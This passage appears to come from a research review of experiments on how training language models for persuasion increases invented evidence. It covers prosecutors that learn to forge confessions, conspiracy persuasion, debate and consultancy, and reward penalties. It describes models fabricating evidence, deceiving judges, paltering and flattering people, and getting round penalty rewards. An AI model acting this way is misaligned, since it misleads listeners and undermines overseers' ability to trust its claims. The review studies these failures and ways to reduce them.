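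That seems to count against the density account, but the test may have been too small to detect the expected effect. The model made about nine fewer claims, so at 0.30 points per claim it should have lost only about 2.7 points. The study's intervals for other variations extend about four points either way, so the study could easily have missed a loss of that size. Conspiracy theories may also differ from policy questions, because a few good facts can be enough to show that a theory is wrong.

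Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that fast access to information might let AI outdo even elite human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against highly paid experts in 18,978 conversations and found the AI more persuasive. That fits the suggestion, although the AI could also have been more persuasive because it was more fluent or more patient.

### From one false claim to seven

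The 500 most persuasive conversations also contained many more falsehoods.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share rated inaccurate | 16.0% | 30.0% |
| False claims per conversation (approximate) | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| Accurate claims per conversation (approximate) | 4.7 | 15.8 |

The last two rows are rough because they come from multiplying averages. (In a July 2025 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues gave slightly lower figures for the most persuasive conditions, 22.1 claims and 29.7% inaccurate, which would make about 6.6 false claims.) People in these conversations received about seven times as many false claims as usual and more than three times as many accurate ones.

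Some of this difference comes from comparing different models, since the most persuasive ones also tended to be less accurate. Comparing one model's responses to different instructions is more informative. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, and asked for high-quality facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. These figures imply that nearly half of the additional claims were false.

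The same instruction also lowered the accuracy of claims by GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, from 70% to 56% in the second study and from 82% to 72% in the third. Overall, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims in the second study were inaccurate. GPT-3.5, a model over two years older, was about 13 points more accurate.

David Rand, a senior author of both the *Science* and the *Nature* papers, offers an explanation in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. He says lies are no more compelling than the truth, but a model that has to produce a great many facts will eventually run out of good ones. Zhao and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about long biographies. Accuracy fell much more in the political conversations than in the biographies, perhaps because the model needed facts that supported one side, which are scarcer than facts in general.

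### Cause or by-product

If Rand is right, false claims are a by-product of the demand for more claims. But false claims could also make a model more persuasive, because a model free to invent evidence can make up whatever would be most convincing. Training would then favour inventions directly, even over equally detailed true statements. The overall fall in accuracy fits both explanations.

Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information and compared it with the same model under the ordinary instruction to use facts. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, while persuasion fell by 0.73 points, which was not statistically significant. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval of about −1.7 to +0.3 points for the change in persuasion, so the instruction to fabricate is unlikely to have made the model much more persuasive.

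But the instruction also hardly changed the model's behaviour. A rise of 2.51 percentage points is about half an extra false claim in a conversation with 20 claims. The instruction didn't make the model more persuasive, but we can't tell from this experiment what would happen if a model invented a third of its evidence.

The researchers also fitted an equation to the averages for all of their conditions:

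$$\text{opinion change} = a + bT + cF$$

Here $T$ is the total number of claims and $F$ is the number of inaccurate claims. None of the three studies found a significant positive value for $c$.

If $c$ is zero, a false claim adds as much to persuasion as a true one. Replacing a true claim with a false one makes no difference, because $T$ stays the same. Deleting a false claim lowers $T$ by one and persuasion by $b$ points. With $b$ at 0.30, deleting all 6.8 false claims from one of the most persuasive conversations would lower persuasion by about 2 points, while replacing them with true ones would not change it.

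The estimate of $c$ is also not very precise, because conditions with more claims usually had more false claims too, which makes it hard to separate their effects in a regression. A modest advantage for invented evidence could have gone undetected.

Rewarding persuasion in training can therefore increase false claims even if the reward does not favour them for being false, as in the earlier worked example where raters checked nothing.

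The *Nature* study gives another reason to doubt that models make false claims only when false claims are rewarded. Its chatbots were instructed to stick to the facts, and most of their claims were accurate. Yet the ones arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models may have more information supporting one side than the other. If so, the same reward could lead models to invent more facts on some subjects than on others.

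### Conspiracy theories and the supply of true facts

Experiments on conspiracy theories seem at first to contradict this. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the ordinary version. In the third, the researchers told the ordinary version to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

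| Model | Belief after arguing for the theory | Belief after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it | False claims when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Changes in belief are measured in points on a 100-point scale. This study counted a claim as false if it scored below 40 out of 100. That is a stricter test than Hackenburg and colleagues used, so the two studies' percentages are not comparable.

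Without the accuracy instruction, the model was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at refuting them. The instruction cut its success at promoting them by roughly two-thirds and had no significant effect on its success at refuting them. It may seem odd that banning false claims weakened one side so much if false claims are no more persuasive than true ones.

Both results can hold because it matters whether a model has true claims to use in place of false ones. A model arguing that caffeine helps runners can cite a real trial instead of Harlow and Petersen and be almost as persuasive. A model arguing that the moon landing was faked has far fewer true claims to use. According to an automated check, 91% of the theories that people named were false. The British political positions were matters of opinion with real evidence on both sides, so a model arguing about them would usually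 have some true facts to offer.

Part of the fall occurred because the model, when instructed to be accurate, failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Often it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as that of ordinary GPT-4o. By a rough calculation, weaker arguments account for a little over half of the total fall, and failures to argue for the theory account for the rest.

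The weaker arguments contained nearly as many relevant and checkable claims, 12.0 per conversation compared with 12.6, averaged over both sides. The number of claims therefore can't explain the result, and the true claims that replaced the false ones were probably less damning. The equation treats every claim as equally useful, which is a reasonable approximation for housing or tax policy but a poor one for chemtrails.

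An accurate case for a conspiracy theory could still be persuasive. In the second experiment, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average conversation. Costello and colleagues describe how a model can emphasise suggestive facts and leave out the context. Liang and colleagues found this tactic, called paltering, in their shopping assistant. The most accurate conversations may also have been about theories with more real evidence behind them.

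The accuracy instruction reduced the model's persuasiveness more than these conversations would suggest, which is a little surprising. But the instruction covered logical accuracy as well as true facts, so the model may have added context or mentioned weaknesses in its argument. The experiment shows the effect of instructing a model to be accurate, which is a broader change than removing its false statements.

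#### When models may invent evidence

A fourth experiment used four of the most advanced models available at the time and explicitly allowed them to make up evidence. The table shows the results when the models were told to argue for the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it did so | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
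| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Among the three models that invented evidence freely when allowed to, those with a smaller share of false claims were more persuasive. Three models are far too few to establish a pattern, and part of Gemini's lower score comes from its refusals. Still, if false claims were especially persuasive, one would expect the opposite order.

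GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so a capable commercial model can refuse this kind of task. The training that produced the refusals is not public.

#### What the participants thought of the model

The experiments also recorded something close to approval. In the first one, people who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory rated the model's arguments 4.11 out of 5, against 3.84 among those who had heard the case against. They also said it had told them more that was new, and found it more collaborative. The second experiment produced similar ratings. (A pooled analysis in the paper gives the advantage to the model arguing against the theories, but this conflicts with the paper's own discussion and may be a misprint.)

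Training on these ratings would have rewarded the less accurate model. However, participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, so they may have been reacting to whether the model agreed with them. The ratings don't show whether they liked the false details themselves.

People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Arguments against the theory lowered the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments in favour raised that share by no more than about 9 points with any model, though some models had changed private belief just as much.

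Costello and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to spread claims that might be false because doing so could damage their reputation. If so, asking raters whether they would repeat an answer under their own name might give a better training signal than asking whether they believe it. No participant in these experiments published anything, and no one trained a model on the answers.

### Listeners who never learn the answer

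In all of these studies, people interacted with the model only once. Regular users might learn from experience that a chatbot makes things up, and so might be less likely to believe its invented claims. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with psychology students in the United States.

Each student answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and said how confident he was in each answer. The questions were hard, and students got only about half of them right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer and was allowed to say false things. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. The fifth was about a question the student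 had been very unsure of, and the model always disagreed with him.

Students were told the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. The figures below show how often the model won the final argument.

| The model's record in the first four conversations | Students learned the correct answers | Students did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
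| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Students who never learned the correct answers trusted the model equally whether it had always been right or had been wrong all four times. Students who did learn them became more sceptical, but the consistently wrong model still persuaded most of them. About 40% of students would have switched answers by chance, because they had so little confidence in their first answers. Neither experiment showed that the model was significantly more persuasive on the final question when its answer was true.

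When students started out confident, the model did persuade them more often when it was right. In the first conversation, before the model had a track record, students were more than 90% confident in their answers on average. When the model disagreed with them, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. People seem to resist a false claim better when they know enough to have a firm opinion, even a mistaken one.

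A third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and used a harder final test. The model had to talk students out of correct answers they were about 95% confident in. Among students who received feedback, it succeeded 67% of the time if it had been right earlier and 21% of the time if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, not a significant difference. A message that gave the wrong answer with no argument persuaded 17% of students, compared with 42% for a conversation.

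These results matter for training because most raters, like the students without feedback, seldom find out which answers were false. Experience alone would not teach them to rate a model lower for inventing facts, and a reward model fitted to their choices would not learn to do so either. Corrections can work well when people get them. In the first conspiracy experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the model's false claims reduced belief to 5.8 points below its starting level.

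Jones and colleagues measured whether people accepted wrong answers, but did not test whether invented details were the reason. A wrong answer to a physics puzzle can be convincing because the reasoning seems plausible, even if it contains no invented facts. Of the strategies they looked at, flattering the student was most closely associated with success.

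## Reinforcement learning against a simulated listener

None of the persuasion experiments with people used reinforcement learning to train a model on how much it changed its listeners' beliefs. That would take thousands of new conversations, because the model changes with every update. Researchers who want to optimise a model heavily for persuasion usually use a second language model as the listener. They can also give the persuader a fixed list of true facts, so that anything else it presents as evidence must be invented.

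### Prosecutors at the Old Bailey

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to act as prosecutors. The cases come from trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. The prosecutor receives a summary of the charge and a numbered list of evidence, and has three turns to persuade a juror to convict. The juror, played by a larger model, never sees the list. After each turn it replies and reports how probable it thinks the defendant's guilt is. The reward is

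$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's initial belief in guilt, $\mu_3$ is its belief after the third turn, and $r_f$ is a small score for setting out the answer in the right format. A prosecutor who moves the juror from 10% to 95% earns 0.85 plus the format score. Nothing in the reward depends on whether the evidence exists, although the instructions did ask the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented.

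The main prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues trained them for 100 steps on 1,121 cases and kept another 100 for testing. A neutral juror began 50% sure of guilt, while a stubborn one began 10% sure and was told to give little weight to vague or merely rhetorical arguments. Training raised the stubborn juror's average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 with the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 with the larger one, so that juror ended up about 96% sure of guilt on average.

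The prosecutors also made up far more evidence. Against the stubborn juror, they invented about one claim per game before training and more than six after 100 steps. The smaller model invented something in nearly every game against that juror and in 73% of games against the neutral one.

Another copy of the juror model, which unlike the juror was given the evidence list, counted the invented facts. It counted a claim only if it introduced a checkable fact that wasn't on the list, such as a named person, a document, a date or a number. It put distortions of real evidence in a separate category and didn't count unjustified inferences. This criterion is very close to the definition of fabricated specificity, so the experiment is unusually direct evidence on the question.

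In one case, George Ackerman and David Gutteridge were charged with stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The first round relied mostly on real evidence, including a constable's discovery of the clothes under a bed. The juror put the probability of guilt at 45% and noted that there was no eyewitness to the theft and no confession. In the second round, the trained model filled these gaps by inventing a note in Gutteridge's handwriting: "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also described surveillance video from a pub, timed to the minute, although the trial took place no later than 1913.

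Wei and colleagues don't report accuracy per claim, but it almost certainly fell during training because the supply of true evidence is fixed. For example, if a prosecutor used eight real items both before and after training but went from one invented item to six, the false share would rise from 11% to 43%. With human listeners, however, Hackenburg and colleagues found that selecting persuasive replies lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points, apparently as a side effect.

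The courtroom favoured invention much more. A prosecutor who has used the whole list has nothing true left to add, and a single forged confession can settle a case, while no statistic settles a debate about housing policy. The researchers had also told the juror that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so a juror who takes that literally ought to believe the note.

The trained models also invented more in other persuasion tasks. Wei and colleagues tested them, without further training, as an estate agent persuading a buyer to view a house and as a nutritionist advising a patient on energy levels. Each task had five facts with known answers. Both models made substantially more false claims than before the courtroom training, and the 8B model's count more than doubled. The nutrition test had only 28 versions, all built from the same five facts. The models were still trying to persuade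 somebody in these tasks, so the results don't show whether they would also invent more when answering an ordinary question. In the shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues, the trained models hardly invented more on general tests of hallucination.

### Which strategies moved the juror

To see what the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues searched 8,800 games between the original models and the stubborn juror for 42 persuasive strategies, 11 of which they classed as misaligned. Some of these distort the facts, such as false information and misrepresentation. Others are coercive, such as telling the juror what probability of guilt to report.

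A simple correlation between strategies and final beliefs would be misleading, because some cases are easier to win and some prompts produce better arguments. They therefore subtracted an estimated effect for each combination of prompt and model, $\alpha$, and one for each case, $\beta$:

$$\tilde{y}_i = y_i - \alpha_{c(i)} - \beta_{g(i)}$$

Here $y_i$ is the juror's final belief in game $i$, $c(i)$ is the combination of prompt and model, and $g(i)$ is the case. They made the same kind of adjustment to a variable that is 1 if the prosecutor used a given strategy and 0 if not, then correlated it with the adjusted belief. A positive correlation means that the juror tended to be more convinced than usual for that prompt and case when the prosecutor used the strategy.

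False information, misrepresentation and coercion of the juror's belief were among the strategies most strongly correlated with larger belief shifts, and their use grew most in training. This agrees with the covariance rule that Shapira and colleagues derived. But logical appeals and anchoring (giving the juror an early reference point) also correlated with larger shifts, so honest methods could earn high rewards too. They may have grown less because the models already used them in most games, or because inventing a confession is easier to learn than arguing well from a weak case.

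The correlations don't prove that invention caused the juror to change its mind. In some games, the researchers told the prosecutor to use a particular strategy. Comparing those games with others would have been closer to an experiment, but subtracting the average for each prompt leaves only the differences between games with the same instructions. The result could also understate the effect of invention if the prosecutor invents evidence mainly when the juror is unconvinced, because invention would then appear more often in games that were going badly.

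### Lies or mistakes

A model might invent a witness because it has misread the evidence, or it might do so even though it can identify the claim as false. To test this, Wei and colleagues collected 100 invented claims from each model at steps 0, 50 and 100, then asked the model at each of these steps whether the claims were true. They asked some questions outside the trial, providing the case summary and evidence list. For others, they replayed the trial until just before the invented claim, then had the judge interrupt and require a truthful answer for the record.

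Following Ren and colleagues, Wei and colleagues treat a claim as deception if the model that made it rejects it. If the model accepts the claim, they treat it as hallucination. They found both deception and hallucination. Claims invented later in training were easier to recognise as false, presumably because they were bolder. But given the same claims, models from later in training accepted more of them. Models also accepted more false claims when the question came in the middle of the trial.

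The trained model's inventions were more obvious, but it was also worse at spotting them. These two changes push the share of deception in opposite directions, so the results don't show that the trained model simply lies more. In addition, every claim in this test was false, so a model that had only become readier to answer "true" would seem to have lost some of its ability to tell true claims from false ones.

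The claims may also have included some that shouldn't have counted as inventions. The paper's sample question comes from a case about a supposed ghost in Hammersmith, and it concerns a statement that nobody reported seeing a phantom on a certain night. The rules for counting inventions exclude statements about what is absent from the record, so this one shouldn't have qualified. Such statements are probably harder to judge than a forged confession.

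The model's written reasoning is no more conclusive. In a forgery case, the trained 8B model had already brought the juror to 92%. Before its last turn, it listed the kinds of evidence that would remove any remaining doubt. It then presented a document examiner, bank records and a sworn confession, each with an evidence number that didn't exist. This looks like deliberate invention, but the model never described the items as made up.

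### Instructions, demonstrations and penalties

Wei and colleagues first tried telling the prosecutors which of the 42 strategies they could use and which they couldn't. For some versions, they also fine-tuned the prosecutor beforehand on 614 demonstrations that contained no misaligned strategies. The demonstrations came either from the prosecutor's own original model or from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. In another set of experiments, they changed the reward itself:

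$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f - 0.3\sum_k x_k$$

where $x_k$ is 1 if the auditing model found misaligned strategy $k$ anywhere in the game. The table shows the change in the number of different misaligned strategies per game.

| Remedy | Measured | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Before reinforcement learning | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Instructions and the model's own clean demonstrations | Before reinforcement learning | −19.2% | −27.2% |
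| Instructions and GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations | Before reinforcement learning | −45.1% | −16.4% |
| Instructions and penalty | After 200 steps | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| Instructions, GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations and penalty | After 200 steps | −72.1% | −60.5% |

When the researchers followed the first three remedies with training that rewarded belief change alone, the models quickly returned to misaligned strategies, though those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the others. In one example, a model with full instructions wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims. It then presented an invented letter dated 1 November, which it placed "just one week before" an assault that took place on 3 November.

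Penalties worked much better, although they reduced the gain in persuasion. With instructions and a penalty, the shift in belief grew by 27.3% for the smaller model and 26.0% for the larger, compared with about 76% and 132% when belief alone was rewarded under the ordinary instructions. Adding the GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations to the instructions and penalty increased the gains to 31.0% and 48.5%. Wei and colleagues judge the resulting balance between persuasion and misconduct to be comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. A 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

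Some cases could be won without invention. In the Gutteridge trial, a model trained with all three measures argued from the real evidence and brought the juror to 82% after two rounds, enough for a vote to convict. This is a single example chosen by the researchers, but it shows that the original model stopped relying on the real evidence earlier than it needed to.

The penalties reduced coercion more than distortion, and the formula suggests why. An invented confession lowers the prosecutor's reward by 0.3, so the prosecutor still gains if it raises the juror's final belief by more than 30 percentage points. If honest arguments would leave the juror at 50% and a forged note would raise that to 95%, the prosecutor's reward is 0.40 without the note and 0.55 with it. Further inventions add no penalty, because $x_k$ records only whether the strategy appeared. Telling the juror what to believe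 carries the same 0.3 penalty, but a prosecutor can usually leave such a sentence out without weakening the case. A penalty for each invented claim might have reduced distortion more.

The same way of counting limits what the table shows, because a game with six forged documents and a game with one both count as a single use of false information. This is also why training on belief alone increased the number of misaligned strategies by a little over 25% while the number of inventions more than quadrupled.

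#### Training a model to spot inventions

Because the models had become worse at recognising their own inventions, Wei and colleagues added a second task to the courtroom training, in which the model learned to label claims as true or false. The invented claims averaged about 10 words and the real evidence about 33, so a model could have done well by looking at length alone. To prevent this, the researchers added real items with one detail changed, which were false, and paraphrased items, which were true.

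The models trained to identify inventions became nearly perfect at it, but used almost as many misaligned strategies as models without the extra task. The reward still depended on convincing the juror, so training gave them no incentive to use what they had learned. Penalties reduced misconduct but did not significantly improve detection. Under the test that Wei and colleagues used earlier, inventions that a model can now recognise would count as deception instead of hallucination, so the extra task mostly changed how the model's false claims are classified.

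### Competing for customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar but much smaller effect in more commercial settings. They had Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each source text, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The model had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

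GPT-4o then looked for claims that contradicted the source or had no basis in it. The table shows the share of messages it flagged, averaged over three runs.

| Type of message | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Misleading sales pitches | Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
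| Disinformation in campaign statements | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 flagged posts in 1,024 to 49. Disinformation fell in Llama's posts. The paper's examples do include invented specifics. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another gave 80 deaths in a bombing where the article had reported at least 78.

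Small errors by the checking model matter a great deal when rates are this low. El and Zou checked 20 sales pitches by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 18, but a sample that small can't rule out a 1% false-alarm rate on honest pitches, which would be as large as Qwen's entire starting rate. The results also depended on the audience. When the simulated people had demographic profiles instead of biographies, misleading sales pitches still rose by 18% in relative terms on average. Disinformation rose by 9% on social media and didn't change in the campaign statements.

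The optimisation pressure was also lighter than in the courtroom. El and Zou trained only once on the winners, each chosen from just two candidates. A customer choosing between two pitches may also care more about style than about one extra fact. Their results show that competition can lead models to add invented details even under these conditions, but they don't suggest that it always will.

El and Zou also showed pairs of sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This is close to the gain with simulated customers. But GPT-4o had flagged less than 3% of the trained model's pitches as misleading, so invented features can't explain much of the preference.

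### How far a model listener resembles a person

Simulated listeners are useful only if they respond to roughly the same things as people. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested this using discussions from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes it. They paired 3,016 replies that changed the poster's mind with replies to the same posts that did not, then asked eight models to play the original poster and judge each reply separately.

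The models were wrong 41 to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.08 and 0.18. Some of this error is unavoidable, since another person might also struggle to guess what changed a stranger's mind. But the models also differed systematically from people. People responded more to new material and assertive wording, while models tended to pick replies that stayed close to the original post. Models also gave too much weight to signs of credibility, such as expertise or an authoritative source, and too little to emotional appeals.

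If the simulated jurors in the courtroom experiment overvalue credentials, they would give an invented handwriting expert too much credit, and training would then produce more invented experts than it would with human jurors. But longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models, so people also favor the appearance of evidence.

Wei and colleagues tested their trained models on a second juror, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and found much the same balance between persuasion and misconduct. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) also reports that training against a simulated listener carried over to listener models not used in training. These results are only modestly reassuring, because Chen and colleagues found that models agree with each other considerably more than with people. Simulated listeners may also give in too easily, judging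 by the title of a 2026 paper by Bozdag and colleagues, *Learning to persuade exposes how easily LLMs abandon correct beliefs*.

In a study with human readers, however, training a model directly for persuasion added little to what it gained from imitating persuasive arguments. For *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political questions and measured how far their opinions moved. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the texts at successive stages of its training. The researchers first trained it on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments, which made it more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations. Finally, they trained it on pairs of arguments in which one had moved people further than the other.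 This added only 0.03 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

Hackenburg and colleagues had found the opposite, with imitation adding little and selection by a reward model adding more. Dalmiere and colleagues took their preference pairs from the same dataset they used for imitation, so the model may have had little left to learn in the last stage. They measured only changes in opinion, not the texts' accuracy, so the study can't show whether either stage made the model invent more. It does show that optimising for persuasion doesn't always make a model more persuasive to people.

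The auditing model both supplied the penalties and measured their success, so a prosecutor could have learned to invent things that the auditor missed. Doctoral students in language processing checked the auditor's verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them, for a kappa of 0.81. They reviewed the model's answers instead of starting from scratch, which tends to raise agreement. Their sample came from the original models and the models trained with penalties, but not from the models trained on belief alone, which had the highest counts of invented evidence. However, an invention such as a pub's surveillance video is easy to spot by checking the evidence list.

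El and Zou suggest that real users may punish fabrication because they can draw on outside knowledge. A human juror would probably disbelieve the video, but unless he could see the evidence list, he would have no obvious way to tell that a document examiner or a set of bank records was invented. Training against people might therefore remove the absurd inventions and leave the plausible ones, as in the earlier example where raters always caught the same half of the errors.

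## Debate, where an opponent can challenge false detail

The prosecutors in the Old Bailey experiment had no opponent. A defence lawyer with the same list of evidence could have told the juror that there was no surveillance video, and would have had a strong incentive to do so. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a similar way to train language models, called *debate*, in which two models argue for opposing answers and each tries to convince a judge who knows less than they do.

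Debate still rewards a model for being convincing, but it also rewards its opponent for finding mistakes. If rewarding persuasion always encourages invention, debaters should make things up as freely as the prosecutors did, but if models invent mainly because listeners can't check, an opponent who can check should discourage it.

The scoring rule that Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* shows the incentive:

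$$S_i = \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's final probability for debater $i$'s answer. If the judge is undecided, both debaters score −1. If one debater then exposes a fact the other invented, and the judge moves to 80% in the first debater's favour, the first debater's score rises to −0.32 and the other's falls to −2.32.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. The consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, whereas a model trained with RLHF may be right more than half the time.

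The case for debate depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Most experiments test this by measuring how often judges pick the right answer. They rarely count invented facts, so they are better evidence about whether false claims win arguments than about how many false claims a trained model would make.

### One question, with and without an opponent

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran debates about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. One question asked who Teena is and what she does in the first two chapters. In both answers, she is Eddie's friend and neighbour and goes on a hike with him. In the correct answer they look for uranium, find no radioactivity and have lunch, while in the wrong one Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes.

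A judge in a consultancy might hear only the case for the wrong answer. The debater on that side said that Eddie taught Teena about isotopes during the hike, and quoted a long, genuine passage from the story in which he explains how scientists make elements radioactive. A judge who asked for more could have received a second genuine quotation, about chain reactions, and would have had little reason to doubt either.

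In the debate, the opponent replied that Eddie gives this explanation over dinner, after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking him what a radioisotope is. The first debater insisted that the hike was educational too, then argued that the timing of the lesson didn't matter. The judge chose the right answer with 85% confidence.

Judges struggle to do the opponent's job. In one of the real consultancies, the question was why nobody in a town knew a man called Haron Gorka. The correct answer was that he was a visitor from another star, but the consultant had to argue that he was using a false name. The judge asked directly whether he might be an interstellar visitor. The consultant replied that the story didn't suggest the townspeople knew of any such visitor, and left out a line from the story about centuries of travel between star systems. The judge ended up 55% confident in the wrong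 answer.

### More persuasive debaters and consultants

Khan and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY about stories that were typically about 5,000 words long. Each question came with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Debaters had three rounds of up to 150 words each. A consultant had 300 words a round, so judges could see equally long transcripts of debates and consultations. In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo played the debaters and consultants, and 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

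| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the story itself, so debate closed much of the gap but not all of it.

The researchers then made the arguments more persuasive, mostly with best-of-N selection, in which a model that hadn't read the story picked the most convincing of up to 32 candidates. In some versions, the debater or consultant also rewrote its argument after another model criticised it. The researchers rated the debaters with the Elo system from chess, which uses the same formula as a reward model but on a different scale. A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win 64% of the time.

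As debaters became more persuasive, GPT-4-Turbo judged more accurately. As consultants became more persuasive, it judged less accurately. The arithmetic of consultancy helps to explain this. Let $w_c$ be how often the judge accepts a consultant's answer when it is right, and $w_i$ how often when it is wrong. Since the two cases are equally common,

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}w_c + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - w_i) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_c - w_i)$$

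A consultant who could convince the judge of anything would leave the judge's accuracy at 50%. Selection helped consultants more when they defended the wrong answer, perhaps because they already argued well for right ones. In a debate both sides improve together, so accuracy depends on how much easier it is to argue for the right answer than for the wrong one. On these questions, that advantage grew as the debaters improved.

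So making arguments more persuasive can make judges more accurate if there is an opponent. But apart from a side experiment with GPT-3.5-Turbo, Khan and colleagues improved the arguments by selecting and rewriting them, without training the debaters. The models had also been through RLHF, which tends to make them more honest, and some conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. A less honest model might defend wrong answers more successfully.

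### Quotations that the judge could trust

A simple program also helped the judges. It compared each marked quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and labelled exact matches verified and all others unverified. The judges were told to trust only verified quotations. A reader of the Harlow and Petersen answer has no such labels. The reward model in Wen and colleagues' original reading task didn't have them either, and it wasn't given the story.

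Much of the result may depend on this program. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations so that GPT-4-Turbo judged on arguments alone, accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy. Accuracy was highest when the judge saw only quotations. The researchers warn that without verified evidence, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was correct. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they mostly based their decisions on the quotations.

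The program alone can't explain why debate beat consultancy, since consultants' quotations went through it too, so the opponent must have contributed something. But an opponent is probably much more useful when it can prove its point. Otherwise, the judge hears one debater say a passage exists and the other say it doesn't.

Checking quotations also seems to have changed which arguments succeeded. Debaters improved by selection used more verified quotations on average, and weaker debaters were more likely to use fake ones. In the courtroom, where the juror couldn't tell real evidence from invented, optimising for persuasion had the opposite effect.

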